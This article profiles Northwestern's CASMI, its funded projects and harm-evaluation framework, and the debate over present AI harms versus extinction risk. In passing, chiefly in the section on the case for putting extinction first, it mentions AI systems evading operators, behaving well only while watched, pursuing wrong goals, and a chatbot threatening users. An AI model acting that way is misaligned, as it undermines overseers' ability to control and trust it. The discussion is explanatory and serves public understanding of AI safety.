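# Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) and the debate over present harms and existential risk from AI

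## What CASMI is and what the debate is about

The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) is a research center at Northwestern University. It opened in 2022 with money from Underwriters Laboratories, a nonprofit product-safety organization now called UL Research Institutes. On its website, CASMI says it aims to establish best practices for machine intelligence that is "safe, equitable, and beneficial." It does this mainly by funding and coordinating research at a group of universities, most of it on the kinds of AI people already use.

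Some readers misunderstand CASMI's name because other researchers also use "AI safety" for their work on human extinction and on AI systems that escape human control. The similarly named Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes its subject in *Research Projects* as "high-consequence, societal-scale risks posed by AI." CASMI's director, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond, described a broader and more everyday subject in Northwestern Engineering's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?* (2024). He was concerned with the harm that AI systems cause to individuals, groups and society, and one of his examples was the word-completion feature on a phone.

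### Two orientations

The first orientation centers on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Its landmark text is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Researchers of this orientation work on alignment, which means making AI systems, especially highly capable ones, pursue what people intend. They also work on preventing loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot easily stop or reverse.

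The second orientation is AI ethics, which covers bias, surveillance, misinformation and other wrongs tied to AI systems in use. Its best-known conference is ACM FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Many researchers in the field take a sociotechnical view, studying a system together with the people and institutions that use it. CASMI has close ties to this field. Several of its researchers attended the June 2023 conference in Chicago, and CASMI described the event on its *News* page as "closely aligned" with the center's own workshop the following month.

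Many researchers belong to neither camp, or to both. Marian Croak signed the extinction statement while working in AI ethics, as the Google vice president in charge of the company's center for responsible AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to neither camp. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than treating it as a separate species.

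The debate between the two orientations mixes two separate questions. One is whether extinction or loss of control is likely enough to deserve serious work now. The other is whether attention to such risks draws money and political effort away from present harms, the damage that deployed systems already do. Someone could think existential risk is real and still believe that work on it crowds out more urgent work, or think it remote and see no harm in a few people studying it. Hammond has publicly called talk of extinction a distraction, which is a position on the second question. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" when it introduced its one-sentence statement, and explained that it kept the statement short because people found the most severe risks hard to raise.

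The debate continues. In September 2026 the University of Washington's press office asked five of the university's researchers about AI risk, and introduced UW News' *Q&A* (2026) by saying that recent news about AI safety was feeding "a new wave of political and societal fear."

### Launch, money and leadership

Northwestern and Underwriters Laboratories began working together in 2020 to map the effects of machine learning on human health and safety. On 15 February 2022 they announced CASMI. Underwriters Laboratories committed $7 million over three years, along with expertise and other resources, according to UL Research Institutes' *Underwriters Laboratories and Northwestern University Launch Research Hub Supporting Safety, Equity* (2022). Hammond said at the time that the goal was to "go beyond platitudes" and work out what it means for these technologies to be safe in use.

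The money came through the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), an arm of Underwriters Laboratories that started the same month. DSRI studies the risks of big data, machine learning, AI and autonomous systems. Christopher Cramer, the parent organization's chief research officer, ran it at first. In September 2022, UL Research Institutes (2022) named Jill Crisman, who had worked in AI for three decades, its executive director.

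DSRI funds CASMI and, with Northwestern, which hosts the center, jointly leads its research and operations. Northwestern Engineering's *CASMI Celebrates Launch with Ribbon Cutting, Panel Discussion* (2022) quotes Cramer at the April 2022 opening ceremony calling the approach "not typical for industry working in universities." He also mentioned an advisory board with members from industry. The first five outside researchers to receive CASMI funding, from New York University, MIT, the University of Wisconsin, the University of California, Santa Cruz, and California Polytechnic State University, joined its governance advisory committee. The sponsor and the grantees therefore both have some say in which questions the center takes up. Nothing public suggests that UL has influenced a finding, but this arrangement ties the center more closely to its funder than ordinary research grants would.

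The day's panel was titled "Ethics, Safety, and AI: Can we Have it All?", and its speakers treated ethics and safety as parts of one problem. Yejin Choi, then at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that language models trained on large amounts of text reflect human bias and toxicity. She also argued that laboratory tests are no longer enough, because real situations are more varied and more adversarial than the ones researchers set up.

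Hammond had worked both as an academic and as a builder of AI products before he took the job. According to *Riding the AI Wave*, a profile in Northwestern's alumni magazine (Morris, 2025), he studied philosophy as an undergraduate at Yale, worked as a programmer, and earned a doctorate in computer science at Yale in 1986. He set up a laboratory at the University of Chicago and moved to Northwestern in 1998. In 2010 he and his colleague Larry Birnbaum founded Narrative Science, whose software turned tables of data into prose. Salesforce bought the company in 2021. Hammond also directs Northwestern's master's program in AI, and he once advised the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research on the ethics of autonomous weapons.

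Hammond told Morris he worries most that people who get quick answers from a machine will lose the habit of reasoning for themselves. "I'm not a Luddite," he said. "I desperately want intelligent systems." This is his personal view, and CASMI's research program is much broader.

### What CASMI has funded

The first projects began in spring 2022 at six universities. CASMI then put out an open call, chose eight more projects in November 2022 and announced them in February 2023. Northwestern Engineering's *Funding New Research to Operationalize Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the total for these eight at $2.2 million, across seven institutions: Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Purdue, Minnesota, Wisconsin–Madison and Amsterdam. Each project could receive up to $275,000 over two years. Eight grants of that size total exactly $2.2 million, so every project seems to have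 received the maximum. The round used a little under a third of UL's original commitment.

CASMI wanted results that practitioners could use. Its *Call for Proposals* mentions datasets, open-source code, benchmarks and guidelines as well as papers, and it makes "impact on the practice of developing and evaluating AI" a condition of funding.

The work on data-driven policing is an example. Some police departments use software that predicts where crime is likely, based on records of past crime, to help decide where officers patrol. The danger is a feedback loop in which officers record more offenses where they patrol, those records go back into the data, and the software recommends more patrols on the same streets. Duncan Purves, a philosopher at the University of Florida who studied the problem with CASMI's support, warned that this can hurt minority communities even when the data was collected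 without racial bias.

CASMI hosted a two-day workshop on the subject in June 2022, attended by developers, police, lawyers and community advocates. Purves and Ryan Jenkins, of California Polytechnic State University, then refined their guidance and published it in August 2023 as *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management*. It contains 63 recommendations, all voluntary. Some are cheap to adopt. For instance, many departments already tell officers to spend no more than 15 minutes patrolling one area, and a developer can stop giving them credit for staying longer. Others, such as hiring a chief ethics officer, are expensive. Northwestern Engineering's *Ethical Framework Aims to Reduce Bias in Data-Driven Policing* (2023) cites a count of 196 American law enforcement agencies that were using predictive policing at the time or had used it before.

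Purves and Jenkins start from the premise that place-based policing is "here to stay," which others concerned about the same bias do not accept. *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024) draws on interviews with academics, community organizations and public employees in the Chicago area about a predictive policing tool. It found that people used evidence of the tool's bias to support opposite policies. Some wanted to distribute patrols more fairly or strengthen existing models of policing, while others wanted to reject such tools and turn to repairing communities. The CASMI-supported framework is reformist, since it offers help to departments that have the software but little to residents who want it removed.

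A second line of work concerns fairness. Romila Pradhan of Purdue studies the random forest, a common prediction method that combines the answers of many decision trees, each a series of simple questions about the data. Such a model can do well in training but favor one gender or race over another on new cases. In Northwestern Engineering's *Researchers Investigating Popular Predictor Tool, Working to Mitigate Bias in Data* (2023), Pradhan said she wanted to trace the bias back through the "tiny steps" of the learning process to the training data. Other CASMI researchers reported in May 2023 that a widely used technique for improving accuracy was more likely to worsen fairness for historically disadvantaged groups, a problem that engineers would miss if they checked only accuracy.

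Kenneth Holstein and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon study how people make decisions with AI advice, especially in social work. An AI system in this field learns from labels, such as a record of whether someone judged a behavior to be socially harmful. The label is an imperfect stand-in for what the social worker needs to know, so a system can predict the label well and still give bad advice. The team examines how experienced workers combine such predictions with their own knowledge and is developing methods to help them do it better.

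Sharon Li's project at Wisconsin–Madison comes closest to the concerns about existential risk. It deals with large pre-trained models, which developers adapt to many tasks, and is the only one of the second round's eight projects whose published description names such models (Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3). Li, Rheeya Uppaal and Junjie Hu worked on detecting text from outside the domain a system is meant to handle, so that the system does not treat it as routine. Northwestern Engineering's *Study Finds Simple Method Can Improve Safety for Language Models* (2023) reports that pre-trained language models could do this almost perfectly without the additional training known as fine-tuning. Researchers who worry about loss of control also study unfamiliar inputs, since an AI agent that recognizes a strange situation can ask for help before it acts. But noticing that an agent has begun to pursue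 the wrong goal is a much harder problem than detecting unfamiliar text, and methods that work for text will not necessarily solve it.

CASMI's *Projects* page lists sixteen projects. About half concern how people interact with a system, including stress prediction for pregnant patients, manipulative design in consumer devices, control of assistive robots, and social media recommendations for people with mental illnesses. No project title mentions alignment, loss of control or extinction. In one project that looks ahead, Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern and Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam ask varied groups of people to write scenarios about the effects of new AI technology. The project aims to prepare for plausible social effects, not to forecast superintelligence.

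The mix points to a clear priority on identifiable people, particular uses, and faults that a developer or an institution could fix. But CASMI chose the second round in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and applicants had written their proposals before that. The portfolio therefore shows what the center and its applicants thought important in 2022. It is weaker evidence that they deliberately left out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, which few people outside the field had yet used.

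### Present status

It is hard to tell whether CASMI is still funding research. In November 2024 it won one of that year's 22 Chicago Innovation Awards, and UL Research Institutes' *CASMI Wins 2024 Chicago Innovation Award* (2024) described it as active, with projects at about ten universities. Its public output then stopped. A copy of its news page saved in July 2026 lists nothing after December 2024, although the page carried ten items in August 2024 alone, most of them Hammond's short commentaries on current events.

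The silence roughly coincides with the end of the known funding. The three-year commitment UL made in February 2022 would have run out in early 2025. The second round's two-year grants would have ended a few months earlier, unless CASMI extended them. The news page lists no third round.

Morris, however, described the center as active in fall 2025 and quoted Hammond as saying that it "is funding a dozen projects," on subjects including mental health, children, law, medicine and journalism. If Hammond meant new or continuing grants, CASMI must have found more money or made its existing money last longer. Morris works in Northwestern's communications office, so the profile is better evidence of how the university presents the center than of the center's budget. CASMI's website still described its work in the present tense in June 2026. The engineering school's partnerships page, Northwestern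 Engineering's *Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence*, still listed the center in July 2026, but universities often leave such pages unchanged for years.

The sponsor is still active in the field. On 2 November 2026 UL Research Institutes (2026) announced that Kevin Dixon would lead DSRI. A month earlier, UL Research Institutes and Northwestern had named the latest recipients of a separate grants program for community sustainability projects. The two institutions still work together, but this doesn't show whether they still fund CASMI. Neither appears to have announced a renewal, a closure or a merger with another Northwestern body. A news page can stop being updated simply because the person who wrote it has left, so the evidence doesn't establish that CASMI has closed.

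## How CASMI defines and measures safety

CASMI's documents describe assessing an AI system's safety by finding out how the system works and how people use it, then judging how it affects those people. They give no one-sentence test that a safe system must pass.

### The evaluation framework

Hammond, the philosopher Ryan Jenkins and two other researchers developed the procedure with Underwriters Laboratories before the center existed, and tried it out at workshops in November 2020 and June 2021. *Separating facts and evaluation* (Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) divides the assessment of a machine-learning system into two phases. Evaluators first establish the facts about its data (where it came from, how developers cleaned it, whom it leaves out), its algorithms (which features they use, how developers train and retrain them) and its interaction with users (what the system does, for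 whom, and whether those people can judge its answers). In the second phase, they consider how these facts affect the goals and values of the field where the system is used.

People with different values can agree on the fact of whether a system hands control to a person when it can't reach a decision. Judging the handoff depends on the field, because it may be sensible in a credit assessment but dangerous in a moving car. Jenkins and colleagues concede that philosophers dispute any clean line between facts and values, and that technical choices often have values built into them. They claim only that describing a system and judging it take different methods and expertise.

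The researchers chose to work at the level of a field, such as medicine or law, which falls between existing work on general principles and existing studies of single products. General principles like fairness give developers little guidance because their meaning changes from one setting to another. An opaque model may be harmless when it picks advertisements, for example, but in banking its opacity could be reason enough to reject it. Studies of a single product give precise advice, but it doesn't transfer to other products.

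CASMI's *Roadmap for Research on the Human Impact of Machine Learning Applications* (2022) collects about 200 of the framework's questions that have no good answer yet, such as how to tell whether a dataset represents a population. The roadmap covers immediate harms such as injury and discrimination as well as "longer-term societal effects," by which CASMI means effects such as job loss and the disruption of industries.

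The framework suits a system with one use better than a frontier model. The same chatbot can advise a patient, draft a contract and write software, so evaluators would have to repeat the second phase for every field. General abilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving human overseers, don't belong to any particular field.

### The white paper's five steps

In January 2023 CASMI brought AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other industries to a workshop on what safety in AI means. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Defining Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hammond told them the goal was "not to have one view on what safety is" but to consider the range of possible harms. The resulting white paper came out in May 2023, the same month as the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

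Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond begin their white paper, *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by comparing AI with aviation. Everyone knows roughly what a safe aircraft is: it arrives, its passengers are unhurt, and it doesn't damage the environment. But an AI system might count as safe because it harms nobody, because it does more good than harm, or because it does less harm than whatever it replaces. A driverless car that kills fewer people than human drivers do would be safe by the last standard but not the first. They don't choose among these standards. They propose that the field build a catalog of specific harms and work through it in five steps.

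The work begins with identifying harms, partly by learning from safety workers in older industries and partly by studying AI incidents, recorded events in which a system caused harm or nearly did. Einarsson and colleagues sort harms by who suffers them:

- **Individuals.** A warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and sent a group of people to the hospital. This counts as individual harm, despite the number of victims, because the robot had no systematic bias against any group. Such harms usually come from bugs or poor planning. They may be easy to fix but are hard to discover in advance.
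- **Groups.** A hiring system learned to discriminate against women. The usual cause is biased data, which people who know the field can sometimes spot before anyone builds the system. Repair is harder, since it means correcting the data or collecting more.
- **Society.** Recommendation systems create online echo chambers that radicalize people.

Einarsson and colleagues think societal harms are the hardest to catch because the effect on each person may be too slight to notice until the system has reached a large part of the population. Often the system is also working as its developers intended, so there is no bug to find.

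The next step is mapping, which matches kinds of systems to the harms they tend to cause, so that someone building a social media feed knows to look for echo chambers. The third step is quantifying how serious those harms are, since a system that may wrongly fire people is less harmful than one that may kill them. Remediation means getting owners to fix systems already in use, through legislation, legal liability or audits modeled on UL's product testing. Prevention extends those checks to new systems and gives people outside the development team some influence over them. Einarsson and colleagues call the last two steps largely speculative, because the means of persuading owners hardly exist.

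The white paper also claims that preventing harm in future systems "will be unattainable" until the field has remedied the harm in existing ones. If that is right, even someone who cares mostly about the future should put present harms first. But the paper gives little argument for this beyond saying that prevention follows naturally from remediation. Developers can test a new model for dangerous abilities without first repairing every hiring system. The paper does not discuss extinction or superintelligence, and its 41 references include no alignment research.

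### Severity and scale

Einarsson and colleagues expect the size of a harm to depend on how badly it affects each person and on how widely people use the system. They give no formula and leave the details to the wider field. The simplest formula would multiply severity by the number of harms. The illustration below does this with invented numbers. A fatal crash in a driverless taxi counts as 1 million points. A social media session that leaves someone feeling slightly worse about their body counts as 1 point.

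| System | Uses per year | Chance of harm per use | Harms per year | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, now | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| Taxi, after hundredfold growth | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 100 million |
| Feed, now | 1 million | 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Feed, after hundredfold growth | 100 million | 1 in 10 | 10 million | 10 million |

At equal use, the taxi does ten times as much harm as the feed, both before and after the growth. But a feed can spread much faster than a fleet of cars. If only the feed grows, its total harm reaches 10 million points, compared with the taxi's 1 million, even though no single session is worse than before. Growth doesn't always increase total harm. If the taxi fleet grew a hundredfold while its crash rate fell to a hundredth of its old level, the total would stay at 1 million.

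The result depends heavily on how many slight harms equal one death. With a crash at 100 million points, the enlarged feed would do only a tenth of the harm of the original taxi service. Someone who thinks that no number of bad moods adds up to a death would reject the calculation. Einarsson and colleagues lean toward adding up small harms, and describe body-image problems as growing from "relatively insignificant to catastrophic" when a system reaches millions of people each day. Researchers who work on existential risk usually keep the word "catastrophic" for mass deaths or worse. The multiplication also needs a known rate of harm, and there is none for an event that has never happened.

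CASMI funded an attempt to measure severity more carefully. In *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) propose a Human Impact Scorecard. It is based on Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which judges how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be. Jenkins and Nericcio list twelve capabilities, including bodily health, play and a healthy natural environment. An evaluator identifies the field's goals, picks the capabilities closest to them, and chooses established measures for each capability. In one example, a hospital is choosing between two systems that detect an eye disease from retinal scans. If one gives more false alarms and the other misses more patients, the scorecard should help the hospital weigh unnecessary treatment against late treatment.

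Jenkins and Nericcio admit that the process will often produce several qualitative judgments instead of a single number, and they warn that "the analysis is not the decision." They took technical advice from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist best known for arguing that people will not be able to control superintelligent AI, so the two research communities had some contact. A newer project, described in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tests how models affect people during realistic conversations.

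Even a precise number can measure the wrong thing. Mona Sloane, a sociologist then at New York University, gave an example at a CASMI workshop in July 2023. Researchers had audited two hiring tools marketed as assessing applicants' personalities, and both tools gave different results for the same person's resume and LinkedIn profile. A narrower audit might have checked only whether the tools treated men and women alike. CASMI's *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence* quotes the workshop's co-organizer, Abigail Jacobs of the University of Michigan, calling safety "fundamentally a measurement problem which requires a sociotechnical approach."

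### Medicine, journalism and law

CASMI applied its field-by-field approach most fully at a workshop with the Rockefeller Foundation, which CASMI's *Outcomes* page dates to 24 and 25 June 2024. Doctors, journalists, lawyers and technologists listed the benefits and harms of AI in each profession, ranked them by impact, and turned the most important into questions beginning "How might we?" They also wrote short stories about AI in the near future and described how each profession already tracks its mistakes, for instance through hospital incident reports or complaints about lawyers' conduct.

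In one of the stories, Bill Howard goes to a crowded clinic with a dark spot on his skin. The clinic's diagnostic model learned from images taken by a different kind of machine, and slight differences between the sensors cause it to label every image from the clinic benign. An exhausted doctor accepts the result. Months later, a dermatologist recognizes the spot as skin cancer. In the fact-finding phase, someone checking the data could have noticed that the training images came from a different kind of machine, and someone studying how doctors used the model could have noticed that the doctor had no time to disagree with it.

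CASMI proposed adding such stories to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, alongside real cases. Its method therefore partly involves imagining harms that haven't happened yet, though the published stories stay close to ordinary professional life.

CASMI's workshop report, *AI Safety*, opens by criticizing the way people frame AI issues as fairness, transparency and bias. CASMI calls these abstractions "nearly impossible to operationalize," meaning that developers can't easily turn them into something to measure or do. This criticism separates CASMI from much of AI ethics, whose leading conference has fairness and transparency in its name. CASMI's starting point also separates it from alignment research, whose questions about a system don't depend on the profession the system serves.

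CASMI breaks only partly with AI ethics. The participants' list of medical harms includes lack of transparency, and bias under several headings. CASMI also funds research on fairness. But most entries on the list come with a concrete case, such as a tool that misdiagnoses people with dark skin because it learned mostly from pictures of light skin. CASMI objects to starting with the principle and looking for the harm afterwards.

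### How broad should "AI safety" be?

A definition of safety that includes missed cancers, radicalization and lost jobs can be criticized as too broad. The critics below were not writing about CASMI, but their objections apply to it.

In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI. Yudkowsky wants separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly, because the two problems call for different thinking. Albergotti draws a comparison with the American workplace safety agency, which protects workers from physical harm and isn't expected to retrain people who lose their jobs or to cut carbon emissions. Albergotti also fears that political fights over diversity could damage support for work on bioweapons.

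Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the term "AI safety" had always been broad and that the British government's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. The term's history supports both sides. An influential 2016 paper on AI safety was about unintended and harmful behavior in real-world systems, while other early researchers used the term to refer to catastrophic risks.

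*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, University of York, 2025) raises a more technical objection. It argues that safety engineers cannot properly assess systemic harms, such as the erosion of democratic norms. Engineers need to identify a risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, and decide whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy as much as on the AI system, so the estimates would be mostly guesswork. The paper proposes adding only psychological harm to the traditional list of physical harms and leaving wider social harms to "ethical AI."

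This objection targets CASMI's weakest point, since the white paper itself calls societal harms the hardest to identify and prevent. Fearnley and colleagues would exclude job losses and echo chambers but keep phone addiction and depression, two of the white paper's societal examples, because they are psychological harms. The difficulty of measuring a harm is a reason to doubt the measurements, but it doesn't show that the harm is unimportant or that people responsible for safety shouldn't look for it.

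The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad meaning in *What Is AI Safety?*. They count research as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They point out that the same methods often serve both kinds of concern. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and a field that studied only one would miss the connection. They deny that their definition is so broad as to be empty, because it excludes work on whether power over AI is legitimate and on how AI might help people flourish.

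They also respond to the worry that catastrophic risk would get lost in so large a field. They say it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if work on it prevented the most harm, though they suspect such work would not. Their argument is convincing about what belongs in the field but weaker about the consequences. They imagine a community that ranks every project by the harm it is expected to prevent, and such a community would naturally do well at preventing harm. Real funders and agencies have limited attention and face political pressure, which worries Albergotti.

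This defense only partly supports CASMI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count its work on policing, hiring and medicine as AI safety, but their definition also includes research on loss of control, and they want political discussions of AI safety to include experts on both present harms and loss of control. One center can reasonably specialize in present harms. However, the white paper's goal was to establish "the field of AI Safety" as a whole, and its list of the people that field needs doesn't explicitly include researchers who study catastrophic risk.

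## What CASMI's director has said about extinction risk, and the case against him

CASMI's white paper doesn't discuss extinction, so the center's reputation on the subject comes from what Kristian Hammond has said. He has commented mostly in broadcast interviews and in "Notes on the News," the short commentaries on CASMI's website that he signs as its director. CASMI promoted the interviews under its own headlines, so his personal opinions are easy to mistake for the center's policy.

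### What Hammond said, 2023 to 2025

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May 2023 to warn people about AI. On 22 May the Chicago television station WTTW asked Hammond whether everyone should share Hinton's larger fears. "I would say no, not today," he replied. In the captions to WTTW's *Debate Continues Over Danger, Usefulness of AI* (2023), he compares Hinton to a man who lectures a drunk friend on the long-term effects of alcoholism when the friend is about to drive home and he should be taking away the keys. Hammond's examples of urgent problems were biased systems, systems designed to be addictive, and systems that cause depression in girls and young women. WTTW News' *Tech Leaders, Policy Makers Weigh Both Risks and Potential* quotes him as saying there were "a whole bunch of harms we could actually address immediately."

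Alcoholism is real and can kill, so Hammond's comparison suggests he was disputing the timing of Hinton's warning more than its truth. But people who fear loss of control would liken it to the car crash instead, a sudden event that someone has to prevent beforehand.

The Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement eight days later. Hammond discussed it on *Steve Cochran on The Big 89*, a program on the Chicago radio station WLS, and CASMI headlined the interview "Focus Needs to Be On Current AI Risks, Not Existential Threat." The program's own description, titled *Center for A.I. Safety says artificial intelligence poses 'risk of extinction'*, also mentions the benefits AI could bring with "reasonable regulation."

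In June he was blunter, calling the idea of AI wiping out humanity "shockingly overly dramatic" and a "distraction" from the real issue, according to Scripps News' *Experts*. He also described the lack of regulation as a "real present harm." In October CBS News ran an interview with him under a headline that called most scenarios of AI domination "quite stupid." CASMI's summary of the interview doesn't identify any exceptions.

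Hammond rarely mentioned extinction in his 2024 commentaries, even when he wrote about the companies building frontier models. *Anthropic CEO Comments on the AI Arms Race* discusses only Dario Amodei's point that no single scale can rank language models. In *Statement on EU-US Collaboration on AI Safety*, Hammond (2024) worried that governments would make the problem "so abstract, so overarching" that they would never solve it, and would meanwhile neglect digital addiction and unfair systems. In July, in a note subtitled "Vision or Mirage?", he responded to OpenAI's five-step plan for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

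Hammond returned to general intelligence in August, when OpenAI was developing a reasoning system code-named Strawberry. CASMI's *OpenAI’s Strawberry* sets out his view that language models resemble what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking, which is instinctive. Slow thinking is deliberate, and people use it to plan and to train their own reflexes. Hammond wrote that general intelligence would begin when models "begin to teach themselves how to think." He treated this as an exciting scientific goal and didn't mention danger. OpenAI released the system the next month as o1. The company had used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to get the model to improve its own chains of reasoning. That was at least a step toward what Hammond had described.

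Hammond's most recent statement is in Morris's fall 2025 profile, where he said of chatbots, "They aren't reasoning. They just hold words together." The profile also contrasts AI's everyday threats with "sentient machines turning rogue," but those words are Morris's. Hammond appears to have published nothing about extinction in 2026.

### The 2024 open letter

One of Hammond's commentaries complicates this record. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not to retaliate against employees who go public when those channels fail.

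In *The Open Letter*, Hammond said he had expected warnings about bias, inequality, misinformation and "the risk of losing control over autonomous systems." He called these "the real dangers" and was baffled that the signatories had written about nondisclosure agreements instead. He wrote that they "can write books" and urged them to speak out whatever the consequences, like the rebels in the film *Spartacus*.

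The letter does name those dangers near the beginning. It lists the entrenchment of inequalities, then manipulation and misinformation, then "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction." Hammond lists nearly the same items in the same order but leaves out extinction, and he may well have taken his list from the letter. His criticism also doesn't address the signatories' main argument, that their contracts prevented them from giving the public the details he wanted.

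The post softens Hammond's position on loss of control, since he had not named it among the urgent problems in 2023. But he didn't withdraw anything he had said the year before, and the post doesn't show that he changed his mind about extinction. A military drone can escape its operator's control without threatening humanity, and he had advised a United Nations institute on such weapons.

AI company employees have since made the kind of public appeal he asked for. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, about 1,337 of them, including senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government in a statement to help pace AI progress.

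### The case for putting extinction first

People who give extinction priority start from its irreversibility. A company can withdraw a biased hiring system and compensate the applicants it rejected. Engineers usually make products safer by studying failures, and CASMI's white paper recommends the same for AI. Nobody would be left to study a failure that caused extinction, so any protection against it has to work the first time.

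They also think capability is rising fast enough to make the danger urgent. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that the smarter species tends to dominate, which is why animals, not humans, are in the cages at a zoo. In his view, whoever wins a race to build superintelligence "will lose and take the rest of the world with them." The comparison explains why intelligence brings power, but it is weaker support for the idea that an AI system would want to use that power against people, so the argument also depends on the problem of alignment.

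In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) answer the charge that the extinction statement distracted people from present harms. Both had helped draft the statement and collect signatures for it. They argue that present harms and extinction risk have common causes.

One cause is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of a health system that meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but whose algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because the American health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan argue that if developers make similar mistakes with systems that are better than people at planning and persuasion, those systems could pursue the wrong goals and marginalize or even destroy humanity.

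The other cause is competition with little accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority adopted AI risk profiles for efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. The same pressures would lead companies to give more powerful systems more autonomy before testing them properly.

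Brauner and Chan cite Hinton's estimate that AI could broadly surpass human cognitive abilities within five to twenty years. They say even twenty years is little time to build the international institutions needed to govern such systems. They compare the situation to climate change, where governments must deal with today's floods and air pollution while preventing worse weather later.

Brauner and Chan propose four measures that would help with both kinds of harm: public oversight of the computing power and data used to build AI, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and a shift of money from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects. Audits are the best example, since the white paper also recommends them. An auditor could check a model for racial bias and for attempts to evade its operators. Oversight of computing power would help less with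 present harms, because a discriminatory hiring system may need very little computing power. Brauner and Chan acknowledge that work on the two problems sometimes differs. Even problems with the same cause may need different solutions. The hospital could choose a better measure of need, but that would not help anyone detect a system that behaves well only while people are watching.

Some critics accept that extinction is possible but would give other harms priority. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a "rogue human" using AI could cause the same disasters much sooner than a rogue AI. It adds that the industry leaders who signed the statement are best placed to use AI to gain wealth and power. Brauner and Chan reply that most signatories were academics who don't work for industry. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for dealing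 with present harms first because researchers have limited resources. It also cites evidence that AI progress had slowed as a reason for patience, but the advances of 2026 have weakened that argument.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

By using the word "distraction", Hammond makes a claim about cause and effect that researchers can test. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* states the claim more fully, arguing that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from surveillance, disinformation and other pressing risks.

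The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much participants worried about different kinds of harm.

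Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against a simple version of Hammond's claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and focus it on whatever they heard about last.

The experiments can't settle whether talk of extinction distracts regulators and researchers from present harms. Survey respondents can express great concern about every risk, but a foundation can't give the same million dollars to both alignment research and research on hiring systems, and a legislature has time for only so many bills. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, while the critics fear the effect of years of coverage and lobbying. To test that, researchers would have to trace grants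 and legislation and estimate what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

Policymakers have sometimes addressed both kinds of risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued five months after the extinction statement, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and told federal agencies to act on discrimination in areas such as housing. Hammond discussed the order on WLS and, according to CASMI, said it was about "how we can improve things." President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A background paper for a California State Assembly hearing also asked lawmakers to weigh the common harms of automated decision systems together with the more remote risks of frontier models. These cases show that attention to one risk doesn't automatically take away from attention to the other, though it sometimes may.

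### Is loss of control speculative?

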